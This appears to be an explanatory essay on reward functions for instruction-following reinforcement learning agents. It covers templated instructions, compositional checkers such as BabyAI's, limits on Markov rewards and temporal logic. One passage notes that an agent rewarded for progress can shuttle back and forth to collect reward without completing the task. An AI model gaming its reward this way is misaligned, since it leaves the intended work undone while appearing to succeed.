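# Why hand-designed reward functions limit reinforcement learning to templated instructions, and what escaping that limit would require

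## What does a reward function do when the task is given in words?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to play board games and video games, and to carry out instructions such as "pick up the striped ladder" or "put the red circle above the blue square", given in English or in a simplified language made for the purpose.

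The rules of Go determine who has won, but an English instruction comes with no rule for deciding whether an agent has followed it. Whoever trains the agent must therefore provide a way to decide this for every instruction it might receive.

### One task in a small world

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) built GridLU, a five-by-five grid world surrounded by walls. It contains blocks in three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and three colours (red, blue, green). The agent can step up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up a block in its cell or drops the one it is carrying.

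A *state* is everything true of the world at one moment, including where each block lies, where the agent stands, and what it carries. An *action* is one of the six moves. The *policy* is the part of the agent that chooses actions from what it observes. Formally, it is a function π(a | s) that gives each action a probability in each state, and in current practice it is a neural network. In GridLU, the network receives a 56-by-56-pixel picture rather than a list of coordinates. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts from a new random arrangement of the blocks and, in GridLU, is usually cut off after 30 steps.

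Now fix a single task: get a red circle into the cell directly above a blue square. The reward function r(s) returns 1 if the state contains that arrangement and 0 if it does not. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1; Bahdanau and colleagues used 0.99. Suppose the episode stops as soon as the circle is in place. An agent that finishes on step 10 gets a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. One that finishes on step 25 gets about 0.79, and one that never finishes gets 0. Training involves running many episodes and gradually changing the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

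This arrangement is formally called a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Nothing so far involves language. The agent doesn't need a sentence about circles and squares, because the task never changes and training builds it into the policy. Changing the task to putting a green triangle above the blue square requires writing a different r(s) and training again.

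### From one task to many instructions

The simpler of GridLU's two languages has 990 instructions, so training a separate agent for each would be impractical. The usual solution is to make the instruction an input to both the policy, which becomes π(a | s, c), and the reward, which becomes r(c, s), where c is the instruction, or command. A function that takes an instruction and a state and returns a reward is called a *language-conditional reward function*. It can give the same arrangement of blocks a reward of 1 under one instruction and 0 under another.

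*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a policy that takes instructions as input. One module of its network encodes the image, another encodes the words, a third combines the two, and a fourth uses the result to choose an action. Encoding the instruction and observation together is still among the most common strategies, according to *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

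The quantity that training tries to raise is then an average over instructions as well as over starting states:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,s_0)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(c, s_t)\right]$$

J is the total discounted reward the policy collects over T steps, averaged over joint draws of an instruction c and a starting state s₀. A policy that follows "go to the red circle" very well but ignores every other instruction therefore scores badly. An instruction that is never drawn contributes nothing to J, so how the agent later responds to it is a by-product of training on the others.

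*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses this notation, with a reward that depends on state, action and instruction, and lets the instruction come from a potentially unbounded space of natural-language text. Building a function that returns the right number is much harder than writing down its symbol.

### Goal states and sparse reward

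For many instructions the right number depends only on how things stand, whatever the route the agent took. Bahdanau and colleagues write Γ(c) for the set of *goal states* of an instruction: all the states in which it counts as carried out. The reward is then

$$r(c, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in \Gamma(c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Even a short instruction can have thousands of goal states. If a red circle must be directly above a blue square on a 25-cell grid with one other block, the pair fits in 20 places, since the square can be anywhere but the top row. The other block can occupy any of the remaining 23 cells, and the agent any of the 25, which makes 11,500 goal states. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" is looser still, because the L can be anywhere and point any way, and stray blue blocks make no difference. Bahdanau and colleagues counted about 390 million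 goal states for GridLU's second language, which has 36 instructions about such shapes. Nobody would list so many states by hand, so either somebody writes a rule that defines the set or a network learns it from examples.

Goal states can't describe everything people ask for. Walking round a table twice leaves the room as it was, so a reward for it would have to depend on the history of states. Bahdanau and colleagues used only commands about end states for simplicity, and most of the early work on simulated worlds took much the same approach.

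A reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else is *sparse*, meaning that most of what the agent does receives no reward. An untrained agent may run for a long time before it receives one. Hermann and colleagues placed an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a single word, such as a shape or a colour, that described one of them. The agent received a reward of 1 for picking the right object and -1 for picking the wrong one, and the episode ended after 300 steps if it had picked neither. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes. It began to learn words once they also trained the network to predict other things, including the next image and the words of the instruction. Language models can have the same problem in training. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) points out that a model that starts out unable to satisfy all the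 constraints in a prompt rarely produces a response worth rewarding.

The obvious remedy, rewarding progress, is risky. If the agent gets a small reward each time it carries the red circle nearer to the blue square, it can step back and forth to collect that reward repeatedly and never put the circle down. When there are many instructions, somebody also has to work out what progress means for each one.

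### What is required, and how to do it

Carrying out an instruction requires understanding what the sentence means, recognising when that has been achieved, and working out how to achieve it. The reward function does the first two, and the policy does the third.

Understanding, in this sense, means fixing Γ(c), which required a decision even in GridLU. English does not settle whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left, so Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that every spatial relation would mean immediate adjacency. Recognising means testing a particular state against that decision. This is easy for a program that can read the coordinates of every block from the simulator, and much harder for anything that has only a picture. The reward r(c, s) does not specify the route to the goal, such as which block to fetch first or which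 way to go round an obstacle.

Bahdanau and colleagues describe this as the difference between what should be done and how it should be done, and one of their experiments separates the two. After training an agent, they changed the physics of the grid so that red squares could no longer move. The agent's success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Those instructions still described the same goal states, and nearly all of them could still be carried out, for instance by bringing the other block to the red square, but the ways of reaching those states had changed.

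The policy must also interpret the words to follow the instruction, but it never has access to Γ(c). It receives only the sentence, the image and an occasional reward of 1, so it learns what to associate with "above" from the states in which that reward arrived. A well-trained agent will therefore learn any mistake the reward function contains about a word, such as treating "above" as adjacency.

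In an older approach, programmers did all three jobs by hand. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, took typed English commands and questions about toy blocks on a simulated table, and carried out the commands with a simulated hand. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes a vocabulary of 200 words, in which a word's meaning could be a small program. To interpret "one" in "pick up the green one", the program had to search earlier sentences for what the word might refer to. Other hand-written programs contained the knowledge SHRDLU needed about blocks and how to move them. Users could define new nouns using words already in the dictionary, but someone had to code those words first. Hermann and colleagues give this hand-coding as the reason such systems came to look too brittle for the full range of natural language.

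With reinforcement learning, the programmer no longer has to specify how to move the blocks. But a programmer who also writes the reward still has to specify what the words mean, in the reward function rather than in the agent.

### Who supplies the reward

During training the reward can come from a program, from a person or from a learned model.

In the simulated worlds of 2017 and 2018, the reward usually came from a *checker*, a hand-written program that decides whether an instruction has been satisfied. An *interpreter* is a checker that covers every instruction in a language. A checker is fast and always gives the same verdict on the same state, but its author must know, for each admissible instruction, exactly which states satisfy it. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that writing rewards for general instruction-following may in the end be as hard as writing a program that interprets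 language directly, as Winograd attempted to do.

Most people can look at a grid and say whether the red circle is above the blue square without such a program, and they can do the same for sentences no programmer thought of. But reinforcement learning needs too much experience for people to supply the reward directly. Luketina and colleagues put the amount at millions or billions of interactions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

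A person would need roughly seven to twelve years of full-time work to judge every episode in a single GridLU training run, even on a five-by-five grid. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their agents on the simpler language for 500 million steps, or about 17 million episodes of 30 steps each. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At that speed, judging each GridLU episode once would take between 14,000 and 23,000 hours, and Bahdanau and colleagues ran every experiment five times.

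The remaining possibility is to collect a limited number of human judgements or examples and train a second network, a *reward model*, to supply the rest. Christiano and colleagues did this for video games and simulated robots, one task at a time, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Building a reward model for instructions is harder because the model must be accurate for many sentences, including some for which it has seen few or no examples.

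Most researchers who trained agents on instructions wrote the check for whether each instruction had been carried out themselves, and kept the language limited enough to make this manageable. They often used *templates*, fixed sentence patterns with slots, such as "put the X on the Y". Does a hand-written reward restrict an agent to such instructions, or does it only make richer ones more work to support? If the reward comes from something else, what must that source get right before an agent can learn from sentences for which nobody has written a check?

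## Why did hand-written rewards lead to templated instructions?

Bahdanau and colleagues argued that hand-written rewards become impractical as the language grows, which would explain why early researchers kept to a few templates. They are partly right, but they overstate how much a programmer has to write and leave out another reason for using templates.

### The interpreter argument

The argument has three steps:

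1. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every instruction that the agent receives in training.
2. If a program supplies the reward, it must test the instruction against the state of the environment to decide whether a reward is due.
3. A program that can do this for every admissible instruction is a full interpreter of the language, and its author must know what each sentence means in that environment.

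Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that writing such a program is at best feasible but laborious. At worst, if the instructions are in ordinary, ambiguous English, the programmer has to solve basic problems of language understanding before training can begin. Solving them would remove much of the need for an agent that learns language from rewards.

Their example of the easier case is "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which many arrangements satisfy. A program can check for this by listing the cells that hold red blocks and comparing the pattern with every permitted L. For example, an L made of four blocks, three in a row and one beside an end, has eight orientations, counting mirror images. Across all eight, there are 96 ways to place it in a five-by-five grid.

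The programmer also has to decide what the instruction leaves open, such as whether mirror images count (if they don't, the 96 positions become 48), whether one arm can be longer, and whether a fifth red block touching the L spoils it. Most people looking at the grid would make these decisions without noticing, and they might not all decide the same way. Bahdanau and colleagues could in theory have written a checker for their language of shapes, which has nine shape words, but they chose to judge the final state of 200 test episodes themselves.

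One of the three costs they name for programming a reward for language is that it takes an expert programmer. Someone who can see at a glance that the L is finished may be unable to write the test for it. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that reward functions are often hard to engineer, which hampers the practical use of reinforcement learning in general, whereas people can tell each other what they want by describing or demonstrating it.

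Hand-written rewards also require detailed access to the state of the environment, such as the colour and position of every block. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move blocks around a simulated board, using a reward program that relied on the blocks' exact positions. They assumed this access only during training, after which the agent had only images and sentences. To reward a robot in a real kitchen, a similar program would need sensors or some other way to locate everything.

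Finally, hand-written rewards force designers to make hard choices about how words map to the world. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) gave their agent one word at a time and published a table of what each kind of word meant in their simulated room. "Pencil" meant that the agent should find a pencil and bump into it. "Striped" meant bumping into any striped object, and "left" meant the object furthest to the left from the agent's viewpoint. These definitions are sensible for an experiment with two objects in a room, but in ordinary English "striped" describes an object and doesn't tell anyone to walk into it.

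### One function can reward many instructions

A reward function can take the goal as an input, so the job usually doesn't grow with every new sentence, even though the third step of the argument makes it sound as if it does. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a paper on training agents to reach many different goals, gives the general form, in which every goal *g* has its own test f_g that returns 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else.

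Suppose the state is a pair of coordinates (x, y) and the agent's goal is to reach a particular value of x, called g. The programmer can then cover infinitely many goals, one for each number g, with a single rule, f_g((x, y)) = [x = g]. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. *ACTRCE* (2019), which applies the same framework to agents that receive their goals in words, also defines its rewards this way. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) still uses this approach. Its training methods replace an agent's original goal with one it happened to reach and recalculate the reward, which is easy when the goal is an input to the function.

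Bahdanau and colleagues did much the same in the simpler of their own two languages. Its 990 instructions use only five spatial relations and 15 ways of describing a block by its colour, its shape or both. Of these instructions, 150 require the agent itself to stand in some relation to a block, and the other 840 require it to bring two blocks together. A checker can cover all 990 by matching descriptions to blocks and testing the five relations, without a separate definition for each instruction.

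A template is a sentence with slots. Each slot corresponds to an argument of a parameterised checker, so one checker can reward every sentence that the template produces. The instructions produced by one template and rewarded by one parameterised checker form an *instruction family*.

### "Put a mug on the tray"

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, describe the procedure most explicitly. The designer starts with a set of objects that people can name and a set of spatial relations between two objects. For each relation *s*, the designer writes one reward function,

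$$f_s(o_1, o_2),$$

which is positive exactly when object o₁ stands in that relation to object o₂. (Here *s* is the relation. The function also depends on the state of the room, which the notation leaves out.) The simulator then prepares each episode as follows:

1. It picks a few objects at random, and two of them become o₁ and o₂.
2. It picks a relation.
3. It inserts the everyday names of the objects and the relation into a template, such as "Put the X on the Y".
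4. It places the objects and the agent at random in the room and gives the agent the sentence.

In their main experiment, the relation was "on". The room was four metres square and contained a bed, a tray and three smaller objects from a set of ten, which included a mug, a toy train and a robot. Any of the ten objects could fill the first slot, and the bed or the tray could fill the second, so the template produced 20 instructions, and one checker handled the rewards for all of them. For "Put a mug on the tray", it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode if a mug was on top of the tray, at rest, and no longer held by the agent. If the agent put the mug down anywhere else, or put a different small object on the bed or the tray, the episode ended with a reward of 0. Hill and colleagues added these early endings because they made learning much faster.

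With this arrangement, an eleventh small object adds two instructions, and a third surface adds ten. Each addition needs only a 3D model and a name, but a new relation needs a new test. For example, to help the agent learn, Hill and colleagues also trained it on instructions such as "Put a cup near the tray". The simulator checked that the agent had placed the cup on the floor a short distance from the tray. Somebody had to decide how short that distance should be, and that a cup on the tray did not count as near it. The programmer's work therefore grows with the number of relations and sentence patterns, while the number of instructions grows with the product of the choices for each slot.

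This procedure also avoids most of the work of interpreting language. The simulator picks the mug and the tray before it writes the sentence and passes both objects directly to the reward function, so no program has to work out which objects the words refer to. Bahdanau and colleagues' simulator likewise produced the scene and the instruction together. Writing a sentence for a known meaning is much easier than interpreting a sentence, because the programmer needs only one way of saying each thing and can leave out anything ambiguous.

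All that remains of the third step is knowing what each pattern means. The programmer who wrote the "on" checker had to decide that a mug still in the agent's grip is not yet on the tray. Hill and colleagues made an odder decision in their other task, where the template was "Find a X" and the slot took any of 80 nouns. They counted a flag as found once the agent had lifted it more than a metre off the ground and kept it there for five time steps. Most English speakers would say that the agent had found the flag when it saw it. But it is hard to detect in a simulator whether an agent has noticed something, and easy to measure the height of a flag.

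### How other early environments used templates

Hermann and colleagues used templates built around the verb "pick". In the basic form, "pick the X", X could be a noun ("chair"), an adjective and a noun ("striped ladder"), or two adjectives and a noun ("dark purple toothbrush"). The word "object" could replace the noun after an adjective. Their lists contain 40 shapes, 13 colours, 9 patterns and 3 shades. If every word on the lists could fill its slot, this one template would produce about 7,500 instructions.

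The same check works for all of these instructions because the reward always depends on which object the agent picks up. For "pick the pink striped ladder", the simulator might put a pink striped ladder in the rooms along with a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. The agent gets a positive reward for picking up the pink striped ladder and a negative reward for any of the others. Where possible, Hermann and colleagues balanced the rewards so that an agent picking objects at random would average zero and could not do well by ignoring the words.

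They also trained one agent on three tasks together. The instructions were "pick the X object" or "pick all X", "pick the X object next to the Y object", and "pick the X in the Y room", where Y was the colour of the floor. With six colours for the slots, that makes at most 84 sentences. Even the "next to" instructions didn't require the reward program to measure distances between objects. A room might contain several red objects and several green ones, but only one red object would be next to a green one, so the simulator could attach the reward to that object before the episode began. The agent had to work out the relation from what it saw, but the reward program only had to register which object the agent took.

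The templates can describe an object in considerable detail, but the agent can do only one thing with it. They cannot express an instruction to put an object somewhere, leave the red ones alone, or fetch one thing before another.

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) used an even smaller language in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*. They built their environment on the video game Doom and wrote 70 instructions, all of the form "Go to the X", where X was a plain noun such as "torch" or "pillar", or a description such as "tall green torch", "blue keycard" or "smallest yellow object". Sixteen of the 70 repeat another instruction with the adjectives in the opposite order ("green tall torch"), leaving 54 different descriptions.

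At the start of each episode, the simulator chose an instruction, one object that fitted it and four that didn't. The agent received a positive reward for reaching the right object and a negative one for reaching any other, and either ended the episode. To assign the reward, the simulator only had to check which object the agent had reached. Even for "Go to the largest object", it didn't have to compare sizes at that point, because it had already chosen the target. Chaplot and colleagues describe an instruction as a combination of an action, one or more attributes and an object, but "go to" was the only action in the 70 instructions. The language also couldn't describe an object by its position relative to another, as in "the torch beside the pillar".

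*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) varied the action instead of the description. In its world, built in Minecraft, the agent could visit an object by moving on top of it, pick it up, or transform it, which usually meant turning it into ice. There were seven kinds of instruction: "Visit X", "Pick up X", "Transform X", and versions of the last two with the number 2 or 3, as in "Pick up 3 pig". X was one of five animals and other figures, for a total of 35 instructions.

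Oh and colleagues trained their agent in two stages. In the first, the agent received each task as a pair of parameters, such as [Pick up, Pig], instead of a sentence. These are the same two pieces of information that a checker needs. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task and lost 0.1 for every step. In the second stage, another network read a list of up to four written instructions and chose which of the learned skills to use. The agent now earned the reward of 1 only after completing the whole list in the right order, and it received no signal when it finished an individual instruction.

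A checker for such a list has to keep a record of what has happened, because a single picture of the world can't show whether the agent has picked up three pigs or two, or whether it visited the horse before or after transforming the sheep. The record can be just a count for the current instruction and a pointer to its place in the list. Oh and colleagues used 24 of the 35 instructions for training. If an instruction can appear more than once, these make more than 330,000 different lists of four, and the same counter and pointer would work for all of them. However, the language has no adjectives to specify which pig to pick up, and no conditions such as "if you see a sheep".

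One of their experiments shows where a template stops being convenient. They added the action "Interact with", which meant picking up a sheep, a pig or a cat, but transforming a horse, a box or a "greenbot". The sentence pattern stayed the same, but the test depended on the object, so the checker had to account for which group each object belonged to. English verbs and prepositions often change meaning with their objects in this way. A mug is on the tray when it rests on top of it, but a picture is on the wall when it hangs from a nail. Adding "wall" to the second slot of "Put the X on the Y" would require another test for "on".

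### Rewards that ignore the words

Some early work combined programmed rewards with sentences that people had written freely. This conflicts with the second step of the interpreter argument, which assumes that the program must test the instruction itself against the state. A program can instead compare the state with a stored answer.

Misra and colleagues used a collection of instructions for moving blocks that carried company logos. Different people had described the same move in very different ways, such as "Place Toyota block just to the right of The SRI Block" and "Toyota, right side of SRI". Each example in the collection also came with a starting arrangement and a demonstration of the move. The reward function for example *i* used the last state of the demonstration, written here as gᵢ, as the goal:

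$$R^{(i)}(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \text{STOP and } s = g_i \\ -1 & \text{if } a = \text{STOP and } s \neq g_i \\ -1 & \text{if the action fails, for instance because a block is in the way} \\ -\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here δ is a small penalty that encourages short solutions. The formula does not include the words of the instruction, so writing the instruction in another language would not have changed the rewards.

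In *Representation Learning for Grounded Spatial Reasoning*, Janner, Narasimhan and Barzilay (2017) chose the goals first and then had people write the instructions. They generated maps on a ten-by-ten grid, chose a goal cell at random, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe its position relative to the objects around it. One worker wrote, "Go to the cell above the bottommost horse". At the end, each worker had to find the goals again from their own descriptions, which helped filter out most of the ambiguous ones. This produced 3,308 instructions, each 2 to 43 words long, with a total vocabulary of 361 words. The agent received its reward for reaching the goal cell the worker had been shown.

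Both approaches were limited mainly because a stored goal applies to only one scene. If the simulator moves the horses, the cell above the bottommost horse changes, and only a person or an interpreter can identify the new one. Janner and colleagues note that each of their instructions appeared with only one map in training. Bahdanau and colleagues list both approaches among those held back by the difficulty of programming rewards for language, but that diagnosis isn't quite right, because neither reward program contained any knowledge of language.

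A single stored goal also works poorly for instructions that allow many outcomes. It is enough for "Go to the cell above the bottommost horse", which picks out one cell. But under Misra and colleagues' formula, an agent that stops with the Toyota block slightly further to the right than in the demonstration gets -1, even if most people would accept the result. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", a stored goal would reward one L in one position and penalize all the others.

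### The need for millions of episodes

Hill and colleagues give a different reason for templates. Agents need so many training episodes that many researchers have the simulator generate the instructions on demand. Their own agent needed about 7 million episodes to learn the "Find a X" task. For the task of putting objects on the bed or the tray, they stopped training after 30 million episodes, which took about three days.

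People can't write sentences at that rate. At ten seconds a sentence, 30 million would take about 40 years of full-time work. An agent could reuse a smaller collection, but in 30 million episodes it would see each instruction that Janner and colleagues collected about 9,000 times, always on the same map. Misra and colleagues had this problem with their blocks. They point out that a computer game supplies new situations as long as the agent keeps playing, whereas their agent could learn only from the collected instructions. They changed the learning method so the agent would learn more from each example, partly by adding rewards based on the demonstrations.

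Luketina and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used synthetic language. They say researchers did this to make data easy to obtain and to limit the difficulty of the problem. They attribute the rarity of human-written instructions in reinforcement learning to the amount of data the method needs. Separately, they write that wider use of instruction-following requires an automatic way to evaluate whether the agent has completed the task.

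Some researchers also wanted a small language for their experiments. Hill, Clark and colleagues studied how an agent learns its first words, using methods borrowed from experiments on infants. They chose single words and a plain room to keep the experiment controlled, so the reward was not the reason for the small vocabulary.

### Which reason mattered more?

The sentences all sounded alike because training required millions of episodes, and the agents had so few kinds of tasks because each one required a checker.

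Hill and colleagues varied the wording of instructions while keeping the reward test the same. They showed people a room with one small object in red and either the bed or the tray in white, and asked them to tell somebody to put the red object on the white one without mentioning the colours. The answers included "Move the train toy onto the bed" and "place mug in the basket". These instructions contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. Hill and colleagues then tested their agents on them. The simulator had a record of which two objects each person had been looking at, so it could score the agent with the same test it used for templated instructions. One person mistook the train for a tractor and wrote "Put the tractor on the bed". An agent that received this sentence still had to put the train on the bed to succeed.

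Hill and colleagues used the human sentences only for testing, but the simulator could also have rewarded an agent for following them in training. A designer could collect fifty ways of saying "put the mug on the tray" and use the same checker for all of them, in as many rooms as the agent needed. Collecting varied wording takes some time and money, but it doesn't require an interpreter. A designer can use hand-written rewards without templated sentences as long as they know which checker goes with which sentence.

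More instructions would not have given the agents more kinds of tasks, because somebody had to write a test for each kind. Suppose Hill and colleagues had unlimited instructions from people who were free to ask for anything in the room. Some people would have asked for the mug to be put on the tray, and the existing checker could have rewarded those requests once somebody had identified them. Others might have asked for the toys to be arranged in a circle, the bed to be made, or the robot to move somewhere it wouldn't get stepped on. Nobody had written tests for these requests, and it is hard to say what the test for the last one should be.

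The reward had to come from a program because the agents learned so slowly. If an agent had needed only a thousand episodes, people could have written a thousand varied instructions and judged the results themselves. Stored goals were not enough because an agent that trains for millions of episodes needs new scenes as well as new instructions, and each new scene needs its own test for success.

Templates were attractive because they solved all of these problems together. The simulator could use one choice of objects to produce a sentence, a room where the agent could carry it out, and a test of whether it had done so. For example, Bahdanau and colleagues' simulator always supplied the blocks that an instruction mentioned, plus one that it didn't. If a stranger wrote the sentence, a designer would have to provide the room and the test separately, and the test would usually be harder.

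The interpreter argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the variety of tasks. A designer can add nouns, adjectives and paraphrases with little work, but each new kind of outcome needs another piece of code. The number of pieces grows more slowly if the designer combines old tests into new ones, as Oh and colleagues did by combining instructions in a list. BabyAI, a grid world from 2018, extended this idea to a whole grammar.

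## How far can a grammar with a compositional checker go?

If a grammar builds instructions out of smaller parts, a programmer can write one piece of checking code for each grammar rule instead of a separate checker for every sentence pattern. These pieces can call one another wherever the rules refer to one another, so together they cover every sentence the grammar can produce, including sentences nobody has read. This is a serious objection to the claim that hand-written rewards confine agents to a few templates.

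*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) took this approach in a grid world of connected rooms that contain coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Its instructions are in Baby Language, a small subset of English. The researchers contrast this language with templates because they defined the meaning of everything its grammar can generate.

### Counting the instructions

Every description of an object in Baby Language has four parts: "the" or "a"; one of six colours, or none; "ball", "box", "key" or "door"; and one of four locations, such as "on your left", or none. That makes 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 descriptions. Of these, 70 describe doors and 210 describe things the agent can carry. They fit into four kinds of clause:

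| Clause | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| go to (any object) | 280 |
| pick up (anything but a door) | 210 |
| open (a door) | 70 |
| put (anything but a door) next to (any object) | 210 × 280 = 58,800 |

The total, C, is 59,360 clauses. "And" can join two of them, so the number of sentences with one or two clauses is

$$S = C + C^2 \approx 3.52 \times 10^9.$$

"Then" or "after you" can link two of these sentences, but only once per instruction. The number of instructions is therefore

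$$N = S + 2S^2 \approx 2.48 \times 10^{19},$$

which is the figure that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give. GridLU's simpler language had 990.

The total overstates how varied the instructions are. "And" lets the agent do the two tasks in either order, so swapping them changes nothing, and "X after you Y" means the same as "Y, then X". Counting equivalent instructions once leaves about an eighth of the total. About 96% of the instructions consist of four "put" clauses, because "put" is the only verb with two objects to describe.

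Luketina and colleagues describe BabyAI's language as a more complex kind of template. In a sense they are right, because the grammar limits how often connectives can appear and so allows only 820 sentence patterns, each with a slot for every description. But the programmer doesn't need a separate checker for each pattern, just a way to match descriptions to objects, a test for each of the four verbs, and a rule for each of the three connectives. Removing the limit on connectives would make the language infinite without requiring any new checker code.

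### Checking one instruction

BabyAI includes a program that checks whether the agent's sequence of actions has achieved what the instruction asked for. A checker built from the grammar could use these rules:

- A description returns the set of objects that match it.
- "Go to", "pick up" and "open" succeed when the agent does that to any object in the set.
- "Put X next to Y" succeeds when the agent puts down an object from the first set beside one from the second.
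- "A and B" succeeds once both parts have succeeded, in either order.
- "A, then B" runs the test for A until it succeeds, and only then starts the test for B.
- "A after you B" does the same with the parts swapped.

In the instruction "put a ball next to a purple door after you pick up the grey box", the outermost rule is "after you", so the checker begins with the second half. It looks up the grey box and checks whether the agent has picked it up. If the agent puts a ball beside a purple door before then, that doesn't count. Once the agent has the box, the checker records that this part is done and starts testing the first half. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so it has to put the box down and fetch a ball. When it puts any ball beside any purple door, the checker reports success. In their experiments, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues gave a reward only at this point, and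 made it larger if the agent had taken fewer steps.

The checker needs a record that the agent has picked up the box. Suppose one agent picks up the box, puts it back where it was, and then moves the ball, while another moves the ball and never touches the box. The room can look the same at the end, but only the first agent has followed the instruction.

The programmer also had to decide what happens if the agent moves the ball before picking up the box. The agent could fail immediately, it could have to move the ball again, or the early move could count once it picks up the box. The English doesn't settle this. Similarly, "on your left" could mean the agent's left at the start of the episode or its current left, which changes whenever it turns. With a compositional checker, the programmer makes each decision once, and it applies to every instruction in the language.

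### Why the current state is not enough

GridLU's reward function r(c, s) takes only an instruction and the current state, so it can't check the order in which an agent did things, or most uses of "never". If an agent is told never to step on the lava, seeing it on safe ground now doesn't show whether it stepped on the lava earlier.

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

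"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than every other policy.

A smaller case, adapted from another of their examples, shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue one. It should press red in one room and blue in the other, but it doesn't matter which way round. Let a_R and a_B be what it earns over the whole episode from always pressing red or always pressing blue in the first room, and b_R and b_B the same for the second room. The two acceptable policies earn a_R + b_B and a_B + b_R. The two unacceptable ones, which use the same colour in both rooms, earn a_R + b_R and a_B + b_B. Each pair adds up to the same total:

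$$(a_R + b_B) + (a_B + b_R) = (a_R + b_R) + (a_B + b_B).$$

Both acceptable policies therefore can't earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets were tasks that no Markov reward could express. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived cases, but people rarely ask for a random set of policies, so it is hard to say how common the problem is among ordinary instructions.

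They also show that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments without having a single one that works in all of them. This result matters more for a checker that has to work in many different rooms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express three further kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which are about what could happen as well as what does.

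The theorem applies only to rewards without memory. A program can easily reward "always move in the same direction" if it can store the agent's first move and penalise any change. The practical question is how to add memory without writing new code for every instruction.

### Linear temporal logic

One answer is linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its basic units are *atomic propositions*, statements about the environment that are either true or false at each step, such as "the agent is at the door". A *labelling function* L takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it. If p is a proposition, and φ and ψ are any formulas, then the following are also formulas:

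$$\text{true} \;\mid\; p \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi \wedge \psi \;\mid\; \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$$

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. F φ, "eventually φ", is short for true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F¬φ.

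With these symbols, "never step on the lava" is G ¬lava, and "go to the egg, then the door" is F(egg ∧ F door). Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, use a longer example, in which an agent has to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava:

$$\neg lava \;\mathsf{U}\; (egg \wedge (\neg lava \;\mathsf{U}\; (pick \wedge (\neg lava \;\mathsf{U}\; door))))$$

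The agent receives a picture of the grid, which shows where it is but not which objects it has visited. A program can keep track of these by rewriting the formula after every step. When the agent reaches the egg, the program deletes the part about the egg, and the remaining formula describes the rest of the task. The program needs only one rewriting rule for each symbol, so it works for every formula, however long.

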